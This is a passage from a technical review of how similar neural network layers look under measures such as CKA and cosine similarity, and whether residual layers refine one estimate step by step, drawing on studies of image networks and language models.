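Gahtan and colleagues tested this more directly by weakening the copying of the old state. They trained a small 12-layer model on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and multiplied the state by a factor $\gamma$ before each of the two additions in every layer.

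| $\gamma$ | Effective depth divided by layers | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.094 | 3.46 (1.56 at its best) |
| 0.75 | 0.092 | 1.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.124 | 3.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.268 | 3.35 |

They take the rise at 0.50 and 0.25 as evidence that copying causes part of the similarity. But those two models learned only how common each character is, so we can infer little from them about working networks. The result at 0.75 is more informative. Multiplying by 0.75 twenty-four times leaves only 0.1 per cent of the starting state, yet the layers were as similar as with full copying. The updates in that model must have kept re-creating much the same arrangement of inputs.

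### Subtracting the old state

If copying dominates a similarity score, subtracting the old state should reveal more about what the layer computed. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, did this with a score for how well one layer's representation predicts the next. They centre both representations, scale each to a total size of 1 to get $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{Y}$, and find the matrix $A$ that best maps one onto the other:

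$$\text{linearity} = 1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde{X}A - \tilde{Y}\rVert_F^2$$

They describe the score as a generalised Procrustes similarity. A high score is easier to reach than with ordinary Procrustes similarity, because $A$ can be any linear map and is not limited to rotations and reflections.

Razzhigaev and colleagues found linearity scores close to 1 in every text-generating transformer they tested, including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM models. The paper's title draws a strong conclusion from this, but copying the old state already predicts most of the next one. With unrelated updates, the score would be $l/(l+1)$, the same as CKA. If the update is a tenth as large as the new representation, the score is at least 0.99 whatever the layer computes. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the old state, linearity fell considerably, and they attribute the original result partly to the small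 size of the updates.

The updates vary widely when measured separately from the sum. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) measured how much of each feed-forward output's variance a linear map could predict on unseen tokens. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the share was 99.6 per cent in the third layer and 22 per cent in the ninth. Pythia-160M has the same width, depth and activation function, but the share in its second layer was 45 per cent, compared with 95 per cent in GPT-2's. Replacing that layer's feed-forward block with the linear map raised perplexity by 63 in Pythia and by 1.1 in GPT-2.

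A layer that a linear map can replace on its own may not be replaceable together with its neighbours. In *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), replacing the last layer of Mistral 7B with a linear map raised perplexity by only 1.71, but replacing five layers in sequence raised it by 151. Each substitute adds error to the residual stream, so the next one receives states unlike those used to fit it.

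Pushing neighbouring states closer together can make the updates more complex. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small models with a penalty that pushed the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers towards 1. The updates became less linear, and the average score on a set of language tasks rose from 41.1 to 42.8 for a 150-million-parameter model and from 43.3 to 46.1 for a 650-million-parameter model. The researchers suggest that the network compensates for the restricted change between states with more nonlinear processing.

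### Updates along the state and across it

He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, split each update into two parts. The parallel part, $\alpha h$, lies along the current state and only changes its length. The perpendicular part turns it. If $\beta$ is the length of the perpendicular part divided by the length of $h$, the cosine between old and new states, for $\alpha$ above −1, is

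$$\cos(h, h+F) = \frac{1+\alpha}{\sqrt{(1+\alpha)^2+\beta^2}} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\beta}{1+\alpha}\right)^2$$

where the approximation holds for small turns. Adding (−5, 1) to a state of (10, 0) gives (5, 1). The cosine is 0.98, although the layer has removed half of what the state held along its original direction.

In the baseline, $\alpha$ is always zero, but real updates depart from this systematically. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine between update and state in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. It was near zero in the first layer, positive for a short stretch, mostly negative until about the middle of the network, and positive after that. A negative value means that the layer partly cancels the current state, and a positive value means that it strengthens it. The cosines between neighbouring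 states were very high throughout, often close to 1, and did not reflect these changes in sign.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found a similar switch from negative to positive in Qwen2.5 models and used its position as their own measure of effective depth. In Qwen2.5-14B, the switch comes after 28 to 31 of the 48 layers, depending on the task. These values are not comparable with Gahtan and colleagues' effective depth, which was at most 2.3 in their sixteen language models.

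He, Zhang and Yan tested which part of the update matters more by removing each in turn. Removing the parallel part of every feed-forward update in Qwen3-0.6B raised the loss on web text by 0.12, while removing the perpendicular part raised it by 15.96. The comparison is uneven because the parallel part occupies a single direction and the perpendicular part has all the others. Still, in Qwen3-1.7B even slight rescaling of the perpendicular part raised perplexity steeply, while the model tolerated a wider range of changes to the parallel part. Cosine similarity therefore does not measure the parallel part, which matters less, and measures the perpendicular part only relative to the length of the state.

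### What a high score between neighbours can show

A cosine of 0.98 between neighbouring states doesn't show whether the perpendicular part of the update repeats earlier updates. Layer 25 of the baseline network has this score even though its update is entirely new. Stronger evidence of something beyond addition would be a very high cosine in the first few layers, high similarity between layers far apart, or a sudden drop in similarity between neighbouring layers.

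Differences in score within one model can still help to choose which layers to remove. Gahtan and colleagues skipped the two layers of Llama-3.1-8B with the highest cosine between input and output, and perplexity rose from 4.6 to 5.8. Skipping two layers chosen by their effect on effective depth raised it to 662. But a high score does not guarantee that a layer is safe to remove. In OLMo-2-1B, neighbouring layers have an average CKA of 0.97, yet skipping the two highest-cosine layers out of 16 raised perplexity from 6.5 to 17.9.

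## Can a few inputs or tokens make whole layers look alike?

In large image networks, a small group of test images with the same background colour can make a whole block of layers look alike, and the block disappears from the CKA map when researchers leave those images out. In language models, a single token at the start of a text can similarly dominate a layer's representation. When every token counts equally, neighbouring layers still resemble each other, but layers further apart are less alike.

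### One input against a thousand

If the first principal component holds nearly all the variance in both representations, the other terms in the principal-component formula for CKA become negligible, which leaves

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) \approx \langle u_1^X, u_1^Y\rangle^2$$

The score then depends only on whether both layers spread the inputs in the same way along one direction. If one input lies much farther out than the rest, its entry in $u_1$ is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, so that input alone determines the score.

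Suppose two layers each represent the same 1,000 inputs as vectors of 100 numbers. One input, the outlier, has the same vector at both layers, with a length of 100. The other 999 vectors have length 1 and point in random directions, chosen independently for each layer, so the layers have nothing else in common. CKA is computed from each layer's table of dot products between inputs. In that table, the outlier's dot product with itself is about 10,000, and its square is about 100 million. The squares of all the other entries add up to less than half a million. CKA is 0.998 with the outlier and about 0.09 without it.

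This calculation uses the ordinary formula, but Nguyen and colleagues set each input's similarity to itself to zero before comparing the tables. A lone outlier then has almost no influence, because its only large entry is gone, and the score in the example drops to about 0. Several outliers can still dominate if they point in the same direction, because their dot products with one another are also large.

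### Blue backgrounds and white backgrounds

A small group of images was responsible for the similarity blocks in image networks. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) measured how far each test image lay along the dominant component identified in their earlier paper. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. These "dominant datapoints" were the same images across a block's layers. Networks without a block had no separate group of extreme images, and the images with the largest values differed from layer to layer.

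In one ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-10, the dominant images all had blue backgrounds. In another, trained from a different random seed, they had white backgrounds. Networks trained on microscope images of tissue responded to clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots. Every layer in a block carries forward the same simple image property, but that property varies between training runs. This explains why the layers within a block can be so similar to each other and so different from those of the block in another network.

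Nguyen and colleagues left the dominant images out of the measurement without retraining the network. Removing the top 10 per cent eliminated the block in all three ResNet-164 runs they examined, and in one run removing the top 1 per cent was enough. The blocks were weaker in versions of CKA that compare inputs by cosine or distance instead of dot product, and removing the same images eliminated them there too. A high score inside such a block is therefore weak evidence about the other 90 per cent of images.

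To check that colour was responsible, they filled each image with the colour of its top-left pixel. In the first network, solid blue images produced even longer hidden states than the photographs with blue backgrounds, despite containing no object, while solid white images produced much shorter ones. The second network showed the reverse, and solid green had little effect in either.

The block appears early in training, before its contents settle. In a ResNet-110, the first component began to explain most of the variance after about 30 training steps. The similarity map changed little after the first 20 of 300 passes through the training data, but the dominant images kept changing for much longer. Two checkpoints of the same network could have nearly identical maps but quite different representations inside the block.

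Nguyen and colleagues could also train large networks that had no block. They added a penalty whenever a layer's first component explained more than 20 per cent of its variance, and accuracy did not suffer:

| Training data | Network | Standard accuracy (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 164 layers of weights | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38 layers, ten times as wide | 95.7 | 95.9 |
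| CIFAR-100 | 224 layers | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 56 layers | 77.8 | 79.2 |

Other changes to training had similar effects. Randomly altering the colours of the training images weakened the block. Shake-Shake regularisation, which combines parallel branches of each layer in random proportions, eliminated it at every network size tested. Starting from a pretrained network or using smaller batches reduced it, though the largest networks still had one. A network evidently doesn't need the block to do the task, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against concluding that the block itself lowers accuracy, because each intervention may change other things as well.

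These findings don't account for the earlier deletion experiments, in which removing layers inside a block barely reduced accuracy. Those experiments measured accuracy on every test image, so it would have dropped noticeably if deletion had seriously harmed predictions for all but a small minority. Spare capacity may cause both the block and the tolerance to deletion. Deleting layers from networks trained with the penalty would test this. If accuracy still barely fell, the block would be a result of redundancy rather than its cause.

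### The first token of a text

In language models, the usual outlier is the first token of a text, often a beginning-of-sequence marker that developers add to every text. After the first few layers, the norm of its hidden state can be a thousand or more times that of other tokens. Researchers call such extreme values massive activations.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that a massive activation forces a layer's representation of a text towards a single direction. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's state, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other states. Let $\alpha$ be the share of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction. The total along this direction is $M + \alpha R$, and the direction with the largest total must have at least as much. Its share of everything in the layer,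 $p_1$, therefore satisfies

$$p_1 \geq \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

If the first token has length 100 and a thousand others have length 1, the share is at least 91 per cent, even if the others have nothing in common with the first. If the first token has length 1,000, the share is at least 99.9 per cent.

In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, this compression began at the layers where the first token's state suddenly grew. To test whether one caused the other, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the feed-forward part of LLaMA3 8B's first layer adds to the first token. That token's state then stayed at most about twice as long as the others. Their entropy measure of compression, which is near zero when one direction holds almost everything, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the massive state in more than one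 layer, and the researchers had to remove every contribution to prevent compression entirely. In Gemma 7B, the same imbalance arises because the first token's state is long from the start and the other tokens' states shrink.

These compressed layers can look alike because the same token dominates each one, though compression alone would not guarantee this. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the massive activation in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. From there its length stayed stable through the middle layers, and its direction hardly changed with depth or input text. If the inputs to a CKA calculation are the tokens of one text, the ordinary formula will then give a score near 1 for any two layers in this stretch, whatever happens to the other tokens. The other tokens' states grow towards the end of the network, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that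 the ratio of the dominant state's length to theirs fell from over 1,000 to under 10. One token could therefore produce a large middle block in a CKA map, with an edge on either side.

Many studies average the states of a text's tokens before making comparisons, and a single token can dominate that average. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of words this way and at first found cosines of about 1.000 for practically any pair, including random ones, because the first token dominated every average. The study then excluded that token.

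CKA is less affected here because it subtracts the mean. In a left-to-right model, a marker at the start can't receive information from later tokens, so its state is the same in every text. If all texts have the same length, the marker adds the same vector to every text's average, and subtracting the mean removes it. This doesn't work if the lengths vary, or if massive activations fall on different tokens in different texts. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the first delimiter, such as a full stop, keeps its massive activation even when a marker precedes the text. Outliers can also make layers look less alike, as they did in Gemma-3-12B until Gahtan and colleagues rescaled all token states to the same norm.

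### Moving the score without moving the output

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far an outlier can lower the score. Take two identical copies of a representation of $n$ inputs and, in one copy, move a single input $\hat{x}$ farther and farther away. Their theorem implies that CKA between the copies tends to

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

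where the lengths are those before the move and $D$ is roughly the number of directions over which the original variance is spread. With 10,000 inputs, an outlier that began at average length and $D = 100$, the limit is 0.001, although 9,999 inputs have not moved at all.

When a larger group of states is shifted, a shorter distance is enough to change CKA. In a CIFAR-10 network, Davari and colleagues shifted the states of one class in a direction that crossed no class boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted versions fell close to 0, yet the same linear classifier sorted the images in both versions with over 90 per cent accuracy.

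They then retrained whole networks to match a CKA map chosen in advance while keeping their outputs. A small convolutional network had an accuracy of 85.9 per cent before retraining, 85.5 per cent when all its layers were made to look alike, and 85.4 per cent when they were made to look as different as possible. Maps in the shape of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. They also gave wide residual networks the map of a thin one, which removed the structures associated with width. Accuracy fell from 93.9 to 93.3 per cent at twice the usual width and rose from 93.7 to 94.1 per cent at four times.

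Davari and colleagues examined the network whose layers all looked alike and found that part of one class had moved far from everything else. The optimisation had produced much the same arrangement as the dominant images, though it wasn't set up to do so. Retrained networks like these show that networks with nearly the same accuracy can have almost any map. This doesn't mean that ordinary maps are arbitrary, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of their manipulations may not arise in practice.

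CKA can also miss changes that matter. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a text encoder, starting with the smallest. They had to delete 97 per cent of the components before the CKA difference from the original layer exceeded the difference between copies of BERT trained from different seeds. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier reading sentiment from the states had dropped from 80 to 63 per cent (guessing gives 50).

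Orthogonal Procrustes distance was more sensitive. It rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. It exceeded its own threshold at about 85 per cent deletion, when the classifier was still 70 per cent accurate. Successive layers on a CKA plateau could therefore differ considerably in their smaller components, including ones that a classifier relies on.

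CKA did well on another test by Ding and colleagues, in which they checked whether larger distances between BERT layers went with larger differences in sentiment accuracy. Across 120 layers, from ten seeds and twelve depths, the rank correlation was 0.905 for CKA and 0.890 for Procrustes. CKA is thus a reasonable guide to broad changes with depth, but it doesn't reliably show whether two layers hold the same details.

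### What survives when every token counts equally

Averaging cosine similarities token by token is much less sensitive to outlying inputs, because one token in a thousand gets a thousandth of the weight, however large the norm of its state. *OrthoRank* (2025) tracked individual tokens through five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The first token's state barely changed across layers. The other tokens' states were also similar in neighbouring layers, but the differences accumulated until distant layers were dissimilar. An outlying first token can therefore explain an apparent plateau, but not the similarity between neighbouring layers.

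The gradual pattern also appears under more than one measure. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. Token-by-token cosine similarity and CKA were both higher between nearby layers than between distant ones. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of either measure, but a running sum of unrelated updates would also produce it.

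Klabunde and colleagues note that in models such as BERT, a few coordinates have a much larger mean and variance than the rest and can skew every cosine similarity. Rescaling each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 brought the cosines between words closer to human judgements of similarity.

### Checks for a careful measurement

The first check is to plot the length of every input's state at each layer and the share of variance in the first principal component. If either is extreme, the next step is to recompute the map without the 1 per cent of inputs with the longest states, and again without the top 10 per cent. A block that still appears describes most of the data.

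In a language model, the beginning-of-sequence marker should stay in the text but out of the calculation. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models had massive activations only when the marker was present, but that every Gemma model tested predicted text worse without it. A map made by removing the marker from the text would therefore describe a model working under abnormal conditions. Excluding tokens by the length of their state vectors is also safer than excluding them by position, because dropping only the first token would leave in the full stop, which also has massive activations in Llama-2-7B.

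Ordinary CKA is too high when there are few inputs. It compares two layers' tables of similarities between inputs, and in a small sample much of each table is inputs compared with themselves, which are perfectly similar in both layers. For $n$ inputs scattered at random over $d$ equally varied dimensions, two unrelated layers score about $d/(n+d)$. With 512 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.89. The inflation is smaller for real hidden states because they vary mainly along far fewer directions. The version of CKA that zeroes the self-similarities corrects for it. In comparisons between image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images.

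A very low score also needs checking. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) measured a CKA near 0 between the input and output of RoBERTa's first layer. The classifier token starts as the same vector for every text, so subtracting the mean leaves only zeros to compare, and the result is not evidence that the layer transformed the representation completely. Fine-tuning the layer or leaving it out changed the average score by less than 0.2 percentage points.

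Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together, including Procrustes distance, because each responds to different changes. The results also depend on the inputs. When Nguyen and colleagues fed CIFAR-100 photographs to networks trained on CIFAR-10, the blocks of similar layers remained, but tissue images produced very different similarity maps for the same networks.

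## Do similar layers refine the same estimate step by step?

In image networks, the later layers of a resolution stage behave much as iterative inference predicts. They make small changes that lower the loss, and they mainly fix the classification of images that the network was already close to getting right. Early layers can change the representation drastically, and some networks fail without them. In language models, predictions read from the hidden states improve with depth, which would happen whether the layers refined one estimate or carried out distinct steps.

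### Several estimates of one feature

Greff and colleagues gave the idea a statistical form. They assume that within a resolution stage, each coordinate $i$ of the hidden state stands for one feature. For any given image, that feature has a value $A_i$ towards which the layers converge, and its value $a_i^k$ after layer $k$ is an estimate of $A_i$. The layers preserve the feature's identity if each estimate is correct on average over all images:

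$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

Estimates for single images can be far off as long as the errors balance out. Subtracting the same condition for layer $k-1$ removes the unknown $A_i$ and leaves a condition on the update:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - a_i^{k-1}] = \mathbb{E}[F_i] = 0$$

Each coordinate's updates must therefore average zero. On this account, a new level of features begins only where the network changes resolution.

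Greff and colleagues tested whether similar layers refine the same estimate, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a 50-layer ResNet. In the first three stages, the average error was close to zero, and the spread of the errors shrank from layer to layer. In the fourth stage, the estimates were too low on average, contrary to their prediction. The researchers suggest that this stage is a weak link in the architecture.

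The successes are weak evidence too, because a layer's update can average zero even when it replaces one feature with another. Suppose a coordinate is +1 for the half of the images that contain stripes and −1 for the rest, and the next layer changes it to +1 for the half that contain wheels and −1 for the rest. The coordinate averages zero before and after, so the average update is zero. The shrinking spread may simply result from adding updates together. Nobody can observe $A_i$ directly, and if the stage's final state is used instead, the error after each layer is the sum of the updates still to come. In a stage of four layers with unrelated updates of equal size, the spread after successive layers would be proportional to 1.73, 1.41, 1 and 0.

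A visualisation by Chu, Yang and Tadinada, reproduced by Greff and colleagues, shows more directly whether a filter keeps detecting the same feature. It follows one filter through the three layers of the first stage of a 50-layer ResNet. After the first layer, three of the nine image patches that activated the filter most strongly showed light sources and six showed bright reflections. In later layers, eight of the nine showed reflections. The filter became more selective but still responded to much the same thing.

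Some tasks seem to require replacing features instead of refining them. Greff and colleagues compared residual layers with highway layers, an earlier design in which learned gates take a weighted average of the old value and a new one. In a small language model, two highway layers gave a perplexity of 79.1, while four residual layers gave 91.3, hardly better than the 92.6 of plain layers. Greff and colleagues infer that this task required some features to change drastically, depending on which others were present.

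### Updates that lower the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, define refinement by its effect on the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss if the final classifier read the state $h$ directly. For a short update, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_l + F_l(h_l)) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_l) + F_l(h_l)\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(h_l)}{\partial h_l}$$

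The gradient on the right points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A negative dot product therefore means that the update lowers the loss. Repeating the expansion for every layer from $i$ onwards gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

Training reduces the left-hand side, which it can do by making the terms of the sum negative. Each layer then resembles a gradient descent step on the hidden state instead of the weights.

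The equation doesn't require every layer to contribute. The loss could fall from 2.0 to 0.5 because ten layers each lower it by 0.15, or because one layer lowers it by 1.5 and the other nine have no direct effect. Jastrzębski and colleagues therefore measured the cosine between each layer's update and the loss gradient in four kinds of residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The cosine was negative for all layers, and more negative for the later ones.

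In their ResNet-110, which has 54 layers in the sense used here, the cosine between the last layer's update and the loss gradient was about −0.1, so only about 1 per cent of the update's squared length lay along the gradient. To first order, the other 99 per cent had no effect on the loss, so the update only loosely resembled a step of gradient descent.

The same test gives an even smaller cosine in a language model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) applied it to Pythia 6.9B and found that the cosine at every layer was negative at least 95 per cent of the time but never larger than 0.05 in size. This is still far from chance, because the paper compared the updates and gradients for a whole text at once, as vectors of 8.4 million numbers, and only 5 per cent of random pairs of vectors that long had a cosine below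 −0.0006.

A negative cosine shows that a layer's update is useful. But a layer that computes a new feature can also lower the loss, so this test alone can't distinguish refinement from a new stage of computation.

### Large changes first, small corrections later

To separate the two, Jastrzębski and colleagues compared the length of each update with the length of the state it was added to. Two of their networks had no learned maps between resolutions. One kept a single resolution, and the other shrank its feature maps by averaging. In both, the first few updates were up to twice as long as the state, and later ones were much shorter. Deleting the first layer ruined performance, while deleting most of the later layers had little effect.

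The contrast was much weaker in ResNet-110 and in a wide residual network, both of which have learned maps between their resolution stages. Jastrzębski and colleagues infer that these maps make most of the large changes, and that early layers make them instead when a network has too few maps. Overall, they find that the same network can build new representations early on and refine them later. The Taylor approximation is least reliable for large updates, so the comparison with gradient descent applies mainly to the later layers.

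Csordás and colleagues found a similar division in language models. The length of the updates relative to the state was fairly steady in the first half of the network and fell sharply around the middle. If different features lie in perpendicular directions, an update that adds a new feature should have a cosine of zero with the state. They measured positive cosines in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, which fits refining existing features better than adding new ones.

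### Borderline images and a layer applied twenty more times

If late layers make small corrections, they should mostly change answers that are nearly right or nearly wrong. Jastrzębski and colleagues called an image borderline if shifting its predicted probability by less than 10 percentage points would change whether it was classified correctly. They tracked these images through the last five layers of ResNet-110, applying the final classifier to each layer's output. The next layer corrected a substantial share of them, but loss increased on images that were already classified correctly.

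They then applied the last layer 20 more times after training, scaling down its output because the states otherwise grew uncontrollably. Averaged over four runs, accuracy on the borderline test images rose from 43 to 53 per cent. This shows the layer can make further useful corrections, but only 51 of the 10,000 test images were borderline on average, so the gain was about five images. The loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.0010 on the training images and rose on the test images.

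A stricter test is whether one set of weights can serve many layers. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, reported that a residual network with shared weights, which is equivalent to a shallow recurrent network, performed about as well as an ordinary residual network with far more parameters. Jastrzębski and colleagues later could not reproduce this in deep networks. When they made all layers from the fifth onwards in each stage of ResNet-110 share weights, the network did worse on validation images than an ordinary ResNet-38 with about as many parameters.

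The failure began before training had taught the layers anything. Applying the same random operation repeatedly made the states explode, and the gradients with them. The remedy was to give every repetition its own batch normalisation, the step that rescales each feature using its mean and variance over a batch of images, and to start with a small scale. This produced the following test errors:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-100 error (%) |
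|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38, separate weights | 0.57 | 6.99 | 29.66 |
| ResNet-110, shared weights | 0.57 | 6.62 | 29.94 |
| ResNet-182, shared weights | 0.58 | 6.97 | 29.33 |
| ResNet-110, separate weights | 1.73 | 6.13 | 27.54 |

Sharing weights lowers ResNet-110's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by half a percentage point and removes two-thirds of its parameters. On CIFAR-100, accuracy drops by 2.4 points, and the shared network does slightly worse than ResNet-38. The late layers are therefore similar enough to share most of their weights on the easier task, but they are not interchangeable. These results are still compatible with iterative inference in the broader sense, since successive corrections to one estimate may need different weights. More recent language models that repeat a layer by design provide a better test of sharing.

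Making a network more iterative doesn't necessarily make it better. In *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024) developed a training penalty that pushes residual networks towards iterative solutions. They found that the penalty made the networks more iterative but had no useful effect on how well the networks generalised, on standard image sets or images of partly hidden digits.

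### Reading a prediction from every layer

In a language model, the layers would be refining a prediction of the next token. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) calls this the "logits refinement" view, in which depth mainly determines how many times the model refines a shared state.

The logit lens provided early support for the idea that layers refine the same estimate step by step. In GPT-2, its predictions approached the final one roughly steadily from layer to layer. But Belrose and colleagues found that it worked badly on several other models. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some tokens. At most layers, its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.007 bits between the final predictions of a small and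 a large Pythia model.

One reason is that skipping the remaining layers amounts to setting their updates to zero. If those updates have an average other than zero, every prediction lacks the same offset. Layers may also encode the same feature in different directions. Belrose and colleagues therefore trained a correction for each layer, which they called the tuned lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

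The vector $b_l$ supplies the missing offset, and the matrix $A_l$ maps the layer's directions to those of the last layer. Training adjusts both to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. With this correction, perplexity fell steadily with depth in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) explains that the logit lens measures how close a state is to one that the answer can be read from directly, whereas the tuned lens estimates what the state would become after further processing. A tuned lens may therefore find the answer many layers before the model's own output layer could read it.

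The tuned lens's predictions depend on information that the model uses. Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens, then removed each one as the model ran. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. A correction trained for one layer also usually worked on nearby layers, with only a modest rise in perplexity. This transfer is better evidence that features keep their identity across layers than the fall in perplexity with depth, because it shows that nearby layers encode predictive information in similar directions.

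Perplexity can fall from layer to layer without any refinement. In the network of equal, unrelated updates described earlier, the best linear prediction of the final state from the state at layer $l$ is the layer-$l$ state itself, which explains $l/L$ of the final state's variance. With 32 layers, this is 25 per cent at layer 8, 50 per cent at layer 16 and 75 per cent at layer 24. A trained lens would tend to improve steadily through such a network, even though no layer corrects what an earlier one added.

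A prediction can improve with depth whether layers refine the same estimate or do different jobs. Suppose a model must complete "The capital of the country where Mount Fuji stands is". One layer might retrieve Japan, raising the probability of "Tokyo" from 1 to 20 per cent. A later layer might then use that result to retrieve the capital, raising the probability to 90 per cent. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) calls this alternative to refinement the circuit hypothesis, in which individual components do specialised work along distinct pathways.

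### From common words to the right word

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to examine early predictions. They gave four models, including Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, passages from Wikipedia that stopped at random points. In Pythia-6.9B, over 75 per cent of the top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the", compared with about a third of the final predictions. By the last layer, the model had changed about 80 per cent of these early predictions.

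Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". Early layers have little information about the context, so a common word is the best guess, and later layers replace it with one that fits. But replacing "the" with an unrelated noun is not refinement in Greff and colleagues' sense, where every layer estimates the same quantity and the estimate is roughly right from the start.

The early guesses could also come partly from the lens. Even if the hidden state contained no information, the trained offset $b_l$ could reproduce the average frequency of every token, which would make a common word the top prediction. The logit lens, which has no trained parts, shows mostly rare tokens in the early layers, but Gupta and colleagues attribute this to its known failures there. They also trained a tuned lens in which "the" counted for only a thousandth as much as usual, and "the" was still the second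 most common early prediction. This is evidence that the lens is not the only source of the early guesses, though the test covers only one token.

Gupta and colleagues' results on multiple-choice questions suggest distinct steps. In roughly the first half of the network, the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, rose to the top of the predictions. In the second half, the top prediction shifted among them. To test this without the lens, they took the hidden state at the answer position from a question about sentiment and inserted it into a run on a general-knowledge question, at the same layer. Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the four letters after an early insertion, but after a late one it answered "positive" or "negative", which were not options for the general-knowledge question.

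This experiment shows that, by the later layers, the state at the answer position determines which kind of answer the model gives. When the state is inserted earlier, the remaining layers can still replace the inserted information with information from the question. It is less clear that the second half only compares options, because a gradual process would also have some depth beyond which the inserted state determines the answer. The lens predicted the switch well in three of the models but not in Llama 3 8B, where unlisted answers such as "neutral" remained among the top predictions.

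Different tokens also settle at different depths. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, words such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs did so closer to layer 20. Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier predictions need fewer layers. But part of the gap must arise because a common word that is already the default guess needs no further processing to become the top prediction.

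### Neighbouring layers that partly cancel each other

If successive layers refined one estimate in small steps, one might expect their updates to point in similar directions. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in five of seven families of open language models: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. Over about 100,000 tokens, the cosine between the updates of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and was as low as −0.4 for some pairs. Updates from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed in similar directions. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect.

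Two updates with a cosine of −0.2 cancel only a small part of each other. If they are equally long, the second removes a fifth of the first, and their sum is 11 per cent shorter than if they were perpendicular. The states before and after the pair are therefore slightly more alike. Gahtan and colleagues' CKA-based correlations between updates could not detect such opposition.

In OLMo 7B, the cancellation was absent 5 per cent of the way through pretraining, had appeared by 21 per cent and then grew stronger. To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's update up or down before the next layer received it. The cancellation grew almost linearly with the size of the update. When they removed the update, the next layer's update pointed partly in the same direction as the removed one, most clearly in the early layers. *Is One Layer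 Enough?* counts such self-repair as support for iterative inference, but Patrawala and colleagues caution that it may be a separate mechanism.

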